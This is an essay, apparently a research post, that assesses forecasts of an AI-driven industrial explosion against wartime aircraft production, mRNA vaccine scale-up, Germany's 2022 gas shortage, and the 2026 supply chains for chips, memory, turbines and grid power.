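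The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* combines such changes to reach a central estimate of four to eight months per doubling. The case for removing the offices is strong. The historical comparison is more speculative, because Binder could match only 97 of the 398 sectors with older tables, and some of those matches rely on prices adjusted for inflation. One reader thinks even this estimate is much too slow. He argues that most industrial processes run faster when everything is smaller, and his rough analysis of a machine shop that copies itself at a fifth of normal size gave a doubling time of about five weeks. He acknowledges that ovens and electric motors are exceptions.

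A more serious problem is that the table entries are in dollars. Binder says the tables are detailed enough for the dollar figures to follow physical quantities closely. That is probably true of electricity or steel, where a dollar buys much the same thing throughout the industry. It is less true of a category that contains both ordinary products and a few that only one or two factories in the world can make. The model lets the whole category expand at its average cost, including products whose output may be much harder to increase.

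One reader of the series suggested that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year could be the main obstacle to doubling everything else. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required, and that an industry can make up for long lead times by building more plants at once. He added that he had not investigated the matter in detail, and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector. He is right about cost, but a small share of cost is not evidence that the chip industry could expand that fast at any price, which was the reader's concern. In the invented economy, energy was about a tenth of output by quantity, and holding it constant stopped all growth.

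The treatment of imports has a similar weakness. The calculation assumes a closed economy in which the United States makes everything it now imports, using the same capital as American producers in the same category. It does not account for machines that nobody in the country makes. Binder checks the result by repeating the calculation for other rich countries. Leaving out Britain and Ireland, where the data are unreliable, the doubling times for 16 countries with free labour range from 1.0 years in Finland and France to 1.8 in Germany. This is good evidence that the result is not peculiar to American industry. It also suggests that a world economy trading freely would grow at about the same rate, though Binder could not find good enough tables for developing countries. A single country cut off from its suppliers might grow much more slowly.

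The tables also leave out know-how. They include the machinery and construction for a new steel mill, but not the years its operators spent learning to run the old one. Binder assumes that AI that can do everything people can do already has their skills, or can learn them as a new employee would. He expects its spread to resemble the arrival of skilled workers more than the spread of cars or railways. His detailed lags do include some learning, such as the time a new chip plant needs before most of its chips work. But if the machines had to learn tacit skills plant by plant, the build-out would start later than he assumes, though copying trained systems would shorten the delay.

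Binder discusses depletion in more detail, noting that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost do little harm. Iron and aluminium are plentiful. Copper is the most worrying of the common metals, because the copper content of average ore has already fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to 0.5 per cent. In an economy ten times the present size it would fall to about 0.15 per cent, close to the level where copper stops forming separate mineral grains and the energy needed to extract it jumps at least a hundredfold. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Still, ten times the present size is only a little over three doublings, so an economy growing this fast would face the problem within a few years.

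Oil would run short sooner. About half of the recoverable supply is already gone, and building four times today's capital stock would use up most of the rest. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Depletion would mainly slow growth rather than stop it, because industry could run on solar power. With plants running around the clock on a solar grid with four hours of battery storage, the doubling time would be 1.9 years at 2023 costs and 1.5 years at projected 2030 costs. The true doubling times for solar power are probably longer, since a reader objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

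Some tasks may also resist automation. Binder argues that if people must still do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, since everyone freed from the other nineteen tasks could move to the one that remained. By then, he thinks, somebody will probably have automated that one as well. This works if people can learn the remaining task quickly. If it needs ten years of training, only those who already do it can work at first, and output cannot grow much faster than schools can train others. Even if people learn quickly, an economy that doubled every year would reach the twentyfold limit in its fifth year. Without further automation, growth would stop there, as Jones and Tonetti's model implies.

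Binder thinks slow adoption would delay the growth by a few years, a small delay compared with the uncertainty about when the necessary AI will arrive. He thinks regulation would slow it too, but he expects that some country would always allow the robots, and that countries that forbade them would fall behind. These are judgements about politics, and nothing in the input-output tables supports them. Another reader asked who would buy so many goods if people remained in control. Governments in an arms race might buy them, but ordinary consumers would have less reason to give up most of their income to build more factories.

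An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical output caused by automated machines building more machines. When Vasco Grilo reposted Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum, he commented that the analyses show that such an explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That is fair, and Binder partly agrees. He writes in the series that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right. His calculation is still a strong argument against the view that long supply chains must make growth slow even with full automation. If every industry could expand using known methods, the chains could double in a year or two once the right mix was in place.

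It is much less certain that every industry could expand that fast. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments about explosive growth, which it defines as output rising by more than 30 per cent in a year. It warns against high confidence in the forecasts, partly because they use economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them work. Leontief's success with steel came in an economy growing by a few per cent a year. The closest examples of faster expansion come from wars and sudden shortages, when governments and firms tried to expand particular industries as quickly as they could.

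## What have past surges and shortages shown?

Wars and shortages show how quickly real production chains can change. American aircraft makers in the Second World War and mRNA vaccine producers in 2020 and 2021 tried to make far more of their product than anyone had before. In 2022, Germany had to manage with much less Russian gas, which is a more direct test of whether production needs its inputs in fixed proportions.

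### American aircraft, 1939 to 1944

In 1939, American factories made 2,141 military aircraft, about a quarter of Germany's output. Skilled mechanics assembled each plane, adjusting the parts as they went. Most plants worked little more than one shift a day, according to "Expansion of Aircraft Production", a chapter of the American air force's official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. By the summer of 1940, the industry could have made perhaps 15,000 planes a year at full capacity.

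British and French orders, which began in 1938, started the expansion. The floor space of the airframe, engine and propeller plants rose from 9.5 million square feet at the start of 1939 to 25.5 million two years later. *The Production Record*, another chapter of the same history, gives the output. Weight is a better measure than numbers, because the planes became much larger:

| Year | Military aircraft | Airframe weight with spares (million pounds) | Doubling time at that year's growth |
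|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,086 | 25 | |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 90 | 6 months |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 315 | 7 months |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 759 | 9 months |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1,101 | 22 months |

Weight rose 45-fold in four years, doubling about every nine months on average. Growth slowed in 1944 partly because the armed services cut their orders.

The early growth in combat-aircraft production came from older plants, which had added floor space and workers. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, none of the combat-aircraft plants that the US government had authorised since June 1940 had produced a plane, and none reached full production before 1943.

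Car companies also took time to help. Ford set up its Willow Run plant in Michigan as a full assembly line for B-24 bombers from the start, but it reached production later than most other airframe makers and needed more of their help than it had expected. In 1944 the plant made more than half as much airframe weight as all of Germany. Car makers contributed most to engines, building about 43 per cent of the wartime total under licence. They did much of this work in new buildings. Dodge's engine plant in Chicago alone had as much floor space as the whole American aircraft-engine industry had at the start of 1941. The car companies therefore mainly contributed managers, engineers and suppliers who already knew mass production.

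The scarcest input to American aircraft production kept changing. Machine tools were short from 1940 to 1942, and almost every major aircraft manufacturer blamed its delays on them at some point. A bomber plant in Omaha that was supposed to be fully equipped by January 1942 had only half its tools by then. Aluminium ran short next. In March 1942 Robert Lovett, a senior War Department official, reported that Ford could double its daily output of one engine if it could get the metal. He had already protested that the navy was still using aluminium for soda fountains. Attempts to build aircraft from steel and wood were disappointing, so the government paid for new aluminium plants, bought metal from Canada, and in 1943 introduced a single system for allocating steel, copper and aluminium. Even the inputs that had seemed hardest to expand caught up within about three years. By the middle of 1943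 there was a substantial surplus of machine tools, and by the end of the year the government was cancelling aluminium plants.

Experienced managers were also scarce. The five leading airframe companies averaged 3,500 employees at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later. *The Production Record* quotes a study that lists the time needed to build management teams among the main limits on how fast the industry could expand. In early 1943 the chairman of the Aircraft Production Board blamed poor management for the delays, while the Army Air Forces blamed shortages of materials. The air force had become the manufacturers' spokesman, so its view deserves some caution.

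Between 1940 and 1944, floor space in aircraft factories grew perhaps twelvefold and the workforce perhaps sixteenfold, while output per worker, measured by weight, nearly tripled. *The Production Record* concludes that new techniques contributed more than anything else to the growth in output, but its own figures suggest that extra workers contributed more. The techniques may still have made the hiring possible, since an assembly line could use unskilled people who might never have learned to build a plane by hand.

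In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2024) studied the same expansion using archival records of individual production lines. Productivity rose with demand, mainly in plants that were short of capacity. These plants improved their methods, sent work to outside firms and reduced absenteeism. In slides for an earlier version, Ilzetzki (2021) put the productivity gain at 0.2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in demand, and found that plants with spare capacity responded by using more of it. Firms could apparently have found some of the better methods before the war, but had little reason to look for them.

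### The mRNA vaccines, 2020 and 2021

An mRNA vaccine carries instructions that the body's cells use to make a harmless piece of a virus, so designing one mostly means choosing the instructions. Chinese scientists released the genome of the new coronavirus around 10 January 2020. By 13 January, the company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had chosen a design. They could work this quickly because researchers had spent years studying related viruses.

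Testing Covid-19 vaccines in people took about nine months. Moderna's first volunteer received a dose on 16 March 2020. The large trials of the Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines both began on 27 July, and American regulators authorised the two vaccines in December. Volunteers needed two doses, three or four weeks apart, and researchers then had to wait for some of them to catch the virus. Pfizer's trial had more than 43,000 participants, and its final analysis rested on 170 cases, 162 of them in people who had received a placebo. A more intelligent designer could not have made those infections happen sooner, but a larger trial could have reached the same number earlier, and so could deliberately infecting volunteers, if regulators had accepted it.

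The companies prepared for production while they waited. No firm had sold an mRNA vaccine before, and Moderna says it made fewer than 100,000 doses of all its products in 2019. Pfizer had hoped to make 100 million doses in 2020 but halved that target in November, partly because supplies of raw materials were growing too slowly. In 2021, Moderna shipped about 800 million doses, and Pfizer and BioNTech made about three billion.

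Lipids, the fatty substances that form a protective particle around the mRNA, were among the scarcest materials. Chemical companies had previously made some of them only in small quantities. Evonik and Merck expanded production in Germany, and Pfizer started making some of its own. Mixing the lipids with mRNA was also hard to scale up, because a larger mixer might not have produced the same particles, so Pfizer's engineers ran many small mixers side by side.

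To fill vials with the vaccine, producers mostly hired existing lines, including some owned by competitors. BioNTech bought a working factory in Marburg from Novartis in the autumn of 2020 and was making mRNA there by February 2021. Regulators increased supply by a fifth without new equipment when they recognised that each Pfizer vial held six doses instead of five.

Some of this relied on supplies diverted from other products. The American government gave its own vaccine programme first claim on filters and disposable bags for bioreactors, and the Serum Institute of India complained that it could not get enough of them for other vaccines.

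The mRNA vaccines are a weak precedent for heavy industry because the quantities were small. A Pfizer dose for adults contained 30 micrograms of mRNA, so three billion doses contained about 90 kilograms. Increasing the output of such a product several thousandfold uses only a tiny part of the world's chemical industry.

### Germany's gas, 2022

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it supplied about 55 per cent of Germany's gas, and Germany had no terminal where ships could unload liquefied gas. In March, a group of economists predicted that a sudden cut-off would reduce national output by 1 to 3 per cent in the first year. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations put the loss at 6 to 12 per cent. In *The Power of Substitution*, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), who had helped to make the lower forecast, compare these forecasts with what happened.

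The pessimists feared a cascade, in which less gas would mean less glass, then fewer bottles, then less medicine. If every industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions, losing a fifth of the gas eventually costs a fifth of industrial output. Even a slight ability to substitute changes this greatly. Let *g* be the gas supply and *y* total output, each as a share of its former level, and suppose that other inputs stay the same. A standard formula then gives

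y = [α·g^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where α is the share of spending that goes on gas, about 1 per cent in Germany, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Moll and colleagues use it to work out the effect of losing a fifth of the gas when the elasticity is 0, 0.05 or 1. The same formula gives the other figures here, including how far output could rise if the gas supply never grew and every other input grew without limit:

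| Elasticity | Output lost if gas falls by a fifth | Output lost if gas falls by half | Highest possible output if gas never grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | today's level |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 36% | 1.3 times today's |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 3.4% | 3.2 times today's |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 100 times today's |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.7% | no limit |

Russia cut gas deliveries to Germany sharply in June 2022 and stopped the flow through the main pipeline at the end of August. Between July and the following March, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41 per cent of its normal consumption. Extra imports from other countries replaced about 33 of those percentage points. Consumption fell by about 20 per cent, which covered the rest of the gap and left some gas for storage. Industry used 26 per cent less and households 17 per cent less. Warm weather explains less than 13 per cent of the saving in 2022.

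National output grew by almost 2 per cent in 2022, shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter and then stagnated. Production in energy-intensive industries fell by nearly 20 per cent, but other industries declined only slightly, so there was little sign of a cascade. Many of the products that these other industries bought from their suppliers were also available from abroad. The chief executive of the chemical company BASF had warned that a cut-off could destroy the entire economy. BASF reduced ammonia production at its main German site and obtained ammonia from its foreign plants and other producers instead. Another firm switched a glass furnace from gas to fuel oil.

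Output figures leave out part of the cost, since Germans had to pay far more for imported energy and real wages fell steeply. Even so, the outcome is strong evidence that a whole economy does not need its inputs in fixed proportions. An individual furnace may have no alternative fuel, but a country can buy the furnace's product elsewhere or use less of it.

The German result is less informative about growth. With an elasticity of 0.05, an economy could lose a fifth of its gas with only modest damage, but it could never grow by more than about 27 per cent if its gas supply stayed the same. Substitution becomes easier as people have time to replace equipment and redesign products, so the elasticity over a decade would be higher. An economy that doubled every year would leave much less time for these changes.

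### Diverted and new capacity

Diverted capacity consists of existing plants, workers and materials that are idle or making something else. Using it is faster than building new capacity, but the same factory can't be diverted twice.

Almost all of Germany's extra gas was diverted from other countries. The world could not produce or ship liquefied gas much faster, so European buyers outbid others for existing cargoes. Germany's first terminal opened in December 2022, about ten months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and its new terminals together supplied about 3 per cent of normal consumption that winter. If every country had lost the same share of its gas at once, none could have made up the loss by outbidding the others.

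The vaccine makers relied heavily on existing factories and filling lines, but they also added mixers and expanded lipid production. It is hard to say exactly how much of their output came from existing capacity and how much from added capacity.

Most of the aircraft programme's buildings were new, but its labour and materials were largely diverted from elsewhere. At full capacity, the 1940 plants would have made less than a sixth as many planes as the industry produced in 1944, and those planes would have been smaller. The workforce, including suppliers, rose from perhaps 100,000 people in January 1940 to 2.1 million at the end of 1943, and most of these workers had to come from other jobs, unemployment or outside the labour market. In early 1942, Lovett estimated that the programme would need more than 80 per cent of the country's aluminium.

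The aircraft industry could draw so heavily on other industries because it started small. It rose from 41st place among American industries to first, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. The whole economy had no larger economy to draw on, and its real output only roughly doubled between 1939 and 1944, even with mass unemployment at the start providing spare workers. The aircraft industry's nine-month doubling time is therefore good evidence that production of one complex product can grow as fast as Binder's model requires, but poor evidence that a whole economy can. However, Binder's automated economy would build its own workers, which wartime America could not do.

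The industry's small size also made long lead times less of a problem. New combat-aircraft plants took about two and a half years to go from authorisation to full production. An industry doubling every nine months grows tenfold in that time, so planners had to start building for an industry about ten times its current size. They could do this because steelmaking and construction were already much larger than aircraft making and did not have to grow tenfold.

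### Better planning with the same machines

Some of the delay in the aircraft programme was clearly avoidable. In August 1940, seven weeks after Congress had voted money for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for only 33 of them, mainly because manufacturers were arguing over profits and taxes. Early estimates of aluminium needs were far too low, and some companies hoarded metal that others needed. Pressure to deliver complete planes left too few spare parts, so by the summer of 1941 the Air Corps was using about a fifth of its new planes for parts. One new plant in New Orleans cost more than 23 million dollars and delivered two aircraft before the war ended.

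An intelligent system might avoid many of these mistakes if it controlled the orders or could persuade the people who did. The gain could be large. The official history estimates that British and French orders brought the peak of American production forward by as much as a year. If output doubles every nine months, starting a year earlier gives two and a half times as much output on any given date during the expansion, although the growth rate stays the same.

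Better methods could also raise the growth rate. During 1943, Boeing's Seattle plant cut the labour needed to make a B-17 airframe from 35,400 hours to 18,600. A system that could pass such improvements to every plant immediately would leave each plant with much less to learn for itself. It might also supply as many managers and engineers as the new factories needed, removing one of the main limits on the wartime expansion. But Ford's slow start at Willow Run suggests that even a detailed plan for mass production needs adjustment on the factory floor. Wartime urgency shortened the time from starting a design to delivering the 500th aircraft, from an average of about four and a quarter years for most models begun before 1939 to three years for later ones.

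A better planner could also have ordered lipids for vaccines in January 2020, but volunteers in the vaccine trials would not have caught the virus any sooner. Building German gas terminals before the war in Ukraine would not have increased the world's supply of liquefied gas. In the aircraft programme, the new managers would still have had to wait for machine tools and aluminium.

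## How fast can chips and electricity be added?

A company that wants more compute today must wait for lithography machines (which print circuits on silicon), memory chips, and the equipment that brings power to a data centre. By October 2026, the leading makers of lithography machines, memory and gas turbines had each promised customers at least half of their expected 2027 output.

### From silicon to a finished chip

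An AI chip begins as quartz. Chemical plants turn the quartz into silicon with no more than about one foreign atom in a billion, and a handful of companies, mainly in Germany, the United States and Japan, make most of the silicon that is pure enough for chips. Wafer makers melt the silicon, pull a single crystal from it and cut the crystal into 30-centimetre discs called wafers. Five companies make most of the wafers. Building a new plant for either step takes two to three years. GlobalWafers, one of the five, broke ground in Texas in late 2022 and opened its plant there in May 2025.

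A chip factory then prints circuits on the wafer, one layer at a time, by projecting patterns of light onto it. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes machines that can print with it. According to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*, customers wait more than a year for one. Until recently, building and testing a machine in ASML's clean rooms took about 22 weeks of that time. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, wants to cut this to 15 or 16 weeks, partly by testing less, so the same rooms could produce about 40 per cent more machines. Assembling the newest type on site takes 250 engineers another six months, according to Intel's figures in Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

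Only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States run factories for the most advanced processors, and TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips. TSMC's first Arizona factory took about three and a half years to go from the start of construction in April 2021 to volume production in late 2024, though the company usually builds faster in Taiwan. Once a factory is running, each wafer takes three months or more to go through it.

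An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips that can feed it data fast enough. The three companies that make it are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In March 2026 the chairman of SK Group, which controls SK Hynix, said that securing more memory wafers takes at least four to five years (Tom's Hardware, *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*, 2026). Single buildings can be finished sooner. For example, SK Hynix planned to build a plant for packaging and testing its memory stacks in about 20 months, starting in April 2026 and finishing by the end of 2027.

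In the last step, another kind of packaging joins the processor and its memory stacks on a shared base. TSMC does most of this work for AI chips, and few other companies can do it. A new plant probably takes about as long to build as SK Hynix's, because packaging equipment is easier to make than EUV machines.

### From a finished chip to a running one

A finished chip needs a server, a building and a power supply, and the power supply now tends to take longest. Electricity from the grid passes through transformers, which change its voltage. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) cites PwC analysts who put the wait for large ones at up to four years. Power Magazine gives lower averages for mid-2025, of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid. By early 2026 the wait for power-station transformers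 had passed 160 weeks, according to ColoradoBiz. Waits are long even though many companies make large transformers. Demand for power-station transformers nearly quadrupled between 2019 and 2025, and factories didn't keep up.

Some builders avoid waiting for the grid by burning gas on site. Three companies hold about 70 per cent of the market for large gas turbines, and pv magazine's *Can solar and energy storage plug the gas leak?* (2026) reports delivery times of up to eight years. In a March 2026 column for Utility Dive, Bobby Noble of the Electric Power Research Institute puts the wait at more than five years for large turbines and 18 to 36 months for small ones.

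Rotor forgings and the blades in the hottest section are the two parts that mainly limit turbine production, according to Power Magazine's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix*. Few companies can forge the rotors, and many of those already supply several turbine makers, so a new turbine maker would have to wait for forgings from the same suppliers. Noble adds that bringing in new suppliers of castings and coatings too quickly could lead to parts that don't last. Binder conceded that his tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger sector, and rotor forgings look like an example, since most forges make things that are much easier to forge.

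A power station also needs permission to connect to the grid. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) reports that the typical American project built in 2024 took 4.6 years from its connection request to commercial operation, compared with 1.8 years in 2008. The next edition gives more than five years for projects built in 2025. The wait may now be getting shorter, because Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) found a median of 4.8 years in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5. A data centre's own connection can take more or less time than a power station's.

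Much of the wait is administrative. The American Public Power Association reports that, of the generating capacity developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13 per cent was running by the end of 2025 and 75 per cent had been withdrawn. Grid engineers therefore spend time studying plants that nobody will build. The wait also varies widely by state. Enverus' *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends* gives an average of 2.9 years to reach construction in Texas and more than seven in California and New York. Developers in all three states can buy from the same turbine and transformer makers, so most of the difference must come from local rules, land and power lines. A government could shorten this part of the wait without new turbine or transformer factories.

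| Item | Who can supply it | Lead time | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip factory | Three companies | About 3.5 years | TSMC's first Arizona factory |
| EUV lithography machine | ASML only | More than 1 year | TNW |
| Added memory production | Three companies for HBM | 4 to 5 years | Tom's Hardware |
| Large transformer | Many companies | 2.5 to 4 years | Power Magazine, ESS News |
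| Large gas turbine | Mainly three companies | 5 to 8 years | Noble, pv magazine |
| Grid connection (US power station) | The local grid operator | About 5 years | Interconnection.fyi, Berkeley Lab |

### Which waits can overlap

These lead times add up to more than twenty years, but most of them can overlap. A company can order its turbines, transformers and lithography machines on the day it starts digging foundations, and can apply for a grid connection before that. It would then have everything in about five years if no single item took longer.

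The steps in chip production must be done in order. A new factory can't produce chips for sale until its equipment is delivered, installed and running, according to Market Business News' *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*. Engineers then run test wafers until enough of the chips work, and each full test takes as long as processing a wafer from start to finish. The processor and memory must both be finished before packaging can begin, and the chip must be packaged before the server can be completed.

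Some steps can be done out of their usual order. Turbine makers have shipped some large machines without their rotors or blades so that construction on the site could continue, and sent the missing parts later. An intelligent planner would probably find many more tricks like this, but the power station still couldn't run until all the parts arrived.

One buyer can overlap the waits more easily than a whole industry can. When the whole industry expands, the waits add up, because each plant makes equipment for the next. If every chipmaker wanted twice as many EUV machines, ASML would first have to expand. It broke ground on a large new site in Eindhoven in September 2026, and the first phase will be complete in 2029, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026). Machines from that site would then have to reach a chip factory and start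 production, so the first extra chips would appear around 2030.

A lead time includes time spent waiting behind other orders as well as time spent on the work itself. The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026) cites the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which found that the average lead time for a gas turbine rose from about two years in 2021 to almost five in 2025. About three of the five years are probably queueing, since turbines did not become that much harder to make. If a factory with five years of orders doubled its output, a new customer would wait two and a half years. A very rich customer could also pay another customer for their place in the queue, as German gas buyers outbid others for cargoes in 2022. The rich customer would get a turbine sooner, but no more turbines would be made.

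### The shortages of late 2026

SK Hynix warned in October 2026 that the memory shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Samsung had predicted in July that the shortage would be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and would not end before 2029 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). Both companies are spending more on factories, but demand from AI keeps rising. Manufacturing is also becoming more complex, which delays new capacity (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*).

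Estimates of the memory shortage are inconsistent. Chee (2026), in *Memory Makers Only Expect To Meet 60% Of Demand By End 2027*, also cites a calculation by Counterpoint Research that production must grow by 12 per cent to end the shortage, while current plans provide for 7.5 per cent. But if supply met only 60 per cent of demand, it would have to grow by two-thirds. SK Group's chairman put the wafer shortfall at more than 20 per cent.

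The people making these forecasts sell memory, and a customer who expects years of shortage is more likely to sign a long contract at a high price. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes some investors' worry that record spending on data centres will end in oversupply. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had lost about half their value since mid-year.

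Fear of a glut also makes companies build more slowly than they could. SK Hynix could evidently afford to build more, since it plans to spend at least 40 trillion won (about $30 billion) on capacity in 2026 and to return 100 trillion won to its shareholders, much of it from one-off investment gains. Turbine makers had too much capacity when the dot-com boom ended, and pv magazine reports that they are now getting more output from existing plants but hesitating to build new ones. Present growth rates therefore depend on how much risk companies will accept. Companies would probably build faster if their orders were guaranteed, as in the aircraft programme.

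AI developers have also obtained memory at the expense of other products. Memory makers moved production from ordinary chips to HBM, and the research firm Gartner predicted that personal computer shipments would fall by 10.4 per cent in 2026 and smartphone shipments by 8.4 per cent. Memory makers can keep shifting production for some years, but eventually they will have little ordinary memory production left to shift.

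Many people in the industry think power limits growth more than chips do. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power. Javier Cavada of Mitsubishi Power told S&P Global that the bottleneck was now the capacity of the turbine supply chain rather than demand or capital. Electrical Contractor cites a Bloomberg report that a third to a half of the American data centres planned for 2026 would probably be late or cancelled, with the turbine shortage as a leading cause. TNW argues instead that ASML's output ultimately limits how fast anyone can build data centres.

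With fixed proportions, every input except the scarcest should pile up. Microsoft's idle chips fit this pattern. But if power were the only limit everywhere, memory would be piling up too, and its price would fall. The shortage probably differs between companies because they can ship chips anywhere but can't move a grid connection, so one company has chips but no power while another has a powered site but not enough memory. Over several years, buyers can match their chip orders to the power they expect to have, and the main shortage may move back and forth between chips and power, as it moved from machine tools to aluminium in 1942.

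### How much power is involved

A data centre's power is usually given in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A site that draws a steady 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses

1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 GWh = 8.76 TWh.

Data centres worldwide used about 485 TWh in 2025, so a 1-gigawatt site running at full power all year would add about 1.8 per cent. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, in its list *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

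The world's data centres use 485 TWh of electricity a year, an average draw of 55 GW. By Noble's figures, customers ordered about 100 GW of gas turbines in 2025. Those turbines could in principle power every data centre on Earth, though many will serve cities and factories and few will run all the time. Existing industries can therefore still supply the electricity AI needs worldwide, but later than its developers would like.

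Wood Mackenzie expects US data-centre capacity to rise from about 24 GW to 110 GW in 2030, ColoradoBiz reports. At a steady 110 GW, the sites would use 964 TWh a year, nearly a quarter of all the electricity the country used in 2024, based on figures in the US Department of Energy's *DOE Seeks Input on Gas Turbine Manufacturing to Increase Domestic Energy Production*. The forecast looks optimistic, because builders had started work on only 5 GW of the 12 to 16 GW planned for 2026.

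### A data centre in 122 days

xAI's first Colossus, in Memphis, is the best counterexample to all these long waits. By the company's account, it had 100,000 Nvidia processors running 122 days after it started work in 2024, and it doubled that number in another 92 days.

xAI could do this because most of what it needed already existed. The building was a disused Electrolux appliance factory. At first the grid could supply only a small part of the power, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. Nvidia and its suppliers were already producing the processors, and would have sold them to another buyer if xAI had not bought them. xAI mostly had to install the equipment, which a company can do faster by assigning more people to it.

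A system with plenty of money could repeat this, perhaps faster, but each repetition would need another suitable building, more spare turbines and more chips for sale. Builders are already running short of turbines, and pv magazine reports that some in the United States are buying refurbished jet engines instead. Colossus is therefore good evidence that one developer can multiply its compute within a year. Because xAI took its chips and turbines from the world's supply, we can learn little from Colossus about how quickly the world's total compute can grow.

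### How fast the total can grow

The speed of growth depends less on lead times than on how much capacity suppliers add each year. ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and planned to ship about 65 in 2026. ASML (2026) planned a 30 per cent increase in 2027 and was considering another 30 per cent for 2028, which would bring output to about 85 machines and then 110. In October the company said that even this would not satisfy its customers and that it was looking for ways to do more, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

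The number of chips depends on all the machines in use, and that grows more slowly than yearly output. ASML had delivered roughly 300 EUV machines by the end of 2025. Another 260 in three years would bring the total to about 560, assuming that chipmakers retire none:

| | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines made, 2025 to 2026 | 48% | 1.8 years |
| EUV machines made, 2026 to 2028 | 30% | 2.6 years |
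| EUV machines in use, end of 2025 to end of 2028 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| US data-centre capacity, 2026 to 2030 (forecast) | 46% | 1.8 years |

Printing capacity should grow somewhat faster than the third row suggests, because newer machines are quicker. A model due in early 2027 will process up to 260 wafers an hour, up from 230 for the current one. ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in factories, which add capacity much sooner than a new machine or building would. An intelligent system might be especially useful here, since speeding up an existing machine depends more on engineering than on materials. But the rest of the factory then has to handle the extra wafers.

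A doubling time of about three years is slow compared with some accounts of an intelligence explosion, but it is seven to eight times as fast as the growth of the world economy (now about 3 per cent a year), and ordinary companies with human workers are planning it. It is also close to the pace at which Binder's automated economy first expands its electricity supply. The EUV capacity used for AI can grow faster than the total for a while, because AI developers can outbid the makers of phones and other products whose chips also require EUV machines.

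It is less clear whether the whole economy could keep up such a pace. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, examines whether delays in building physical capital would prevent economic growth of 30 per cent a year. China sustained about 10 per cent for a long period, with a peak of about 15 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that doubling that peak does not seem far-fetched with AI to help. ASML's plans make this a little more believable, since it runs one of the most complicated factories in the world and expects to manage 30 per cent a year without such help. But ASML is a small part of the economy and can draw workers and parts from the rest of it, as the aircraft industry did.

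### How far away the ceiling is

The ceiling on energy growth is very high. Erdil and Besiroglu compare the 4.4 × 10¹⁶ watts of sunlight that they say reaches the Earth with the 4 × 10¹³ watts that people use. On those figures, energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it equalled that sunlight.

Both numbers seem to be wrong in a way that makes the ceiling look too low. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and people use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so the share is closer to 0.01 per cent and the room for growth is nearly ten thousandfold. The usable room is smaller, because clouds, ice and air reflect about 30 per cent of the sunlight and nobody could capture all the rest. The 55 GW that data centres draw is only about a quarter of 1 per cent of what people use.

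Waste heat would cause trouble earlier. Releasing a hundred times as much heat as people do now, from fuel or nuclear power, would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar power would add much less heat, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate in their review that land sets a lower ceiling on output than sunlight does. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They infer that output could grow roughly a hundredfold, even if each unit kept needing as much land and energy as it does now. In their view, this would still allow explosive growth if the change to full automation took twenty years or less. That limit is slightly generous, because a hundredfold rise over twenty years averages 26 per cent a year, below their own threshold of 30 per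 cent for explosive growth. At a steady 30 per cent, the rise would take between 17 and 18 years. They think land, energy or capital is unlikely to block explosive growth altogether, but accept that the fast period might be short.

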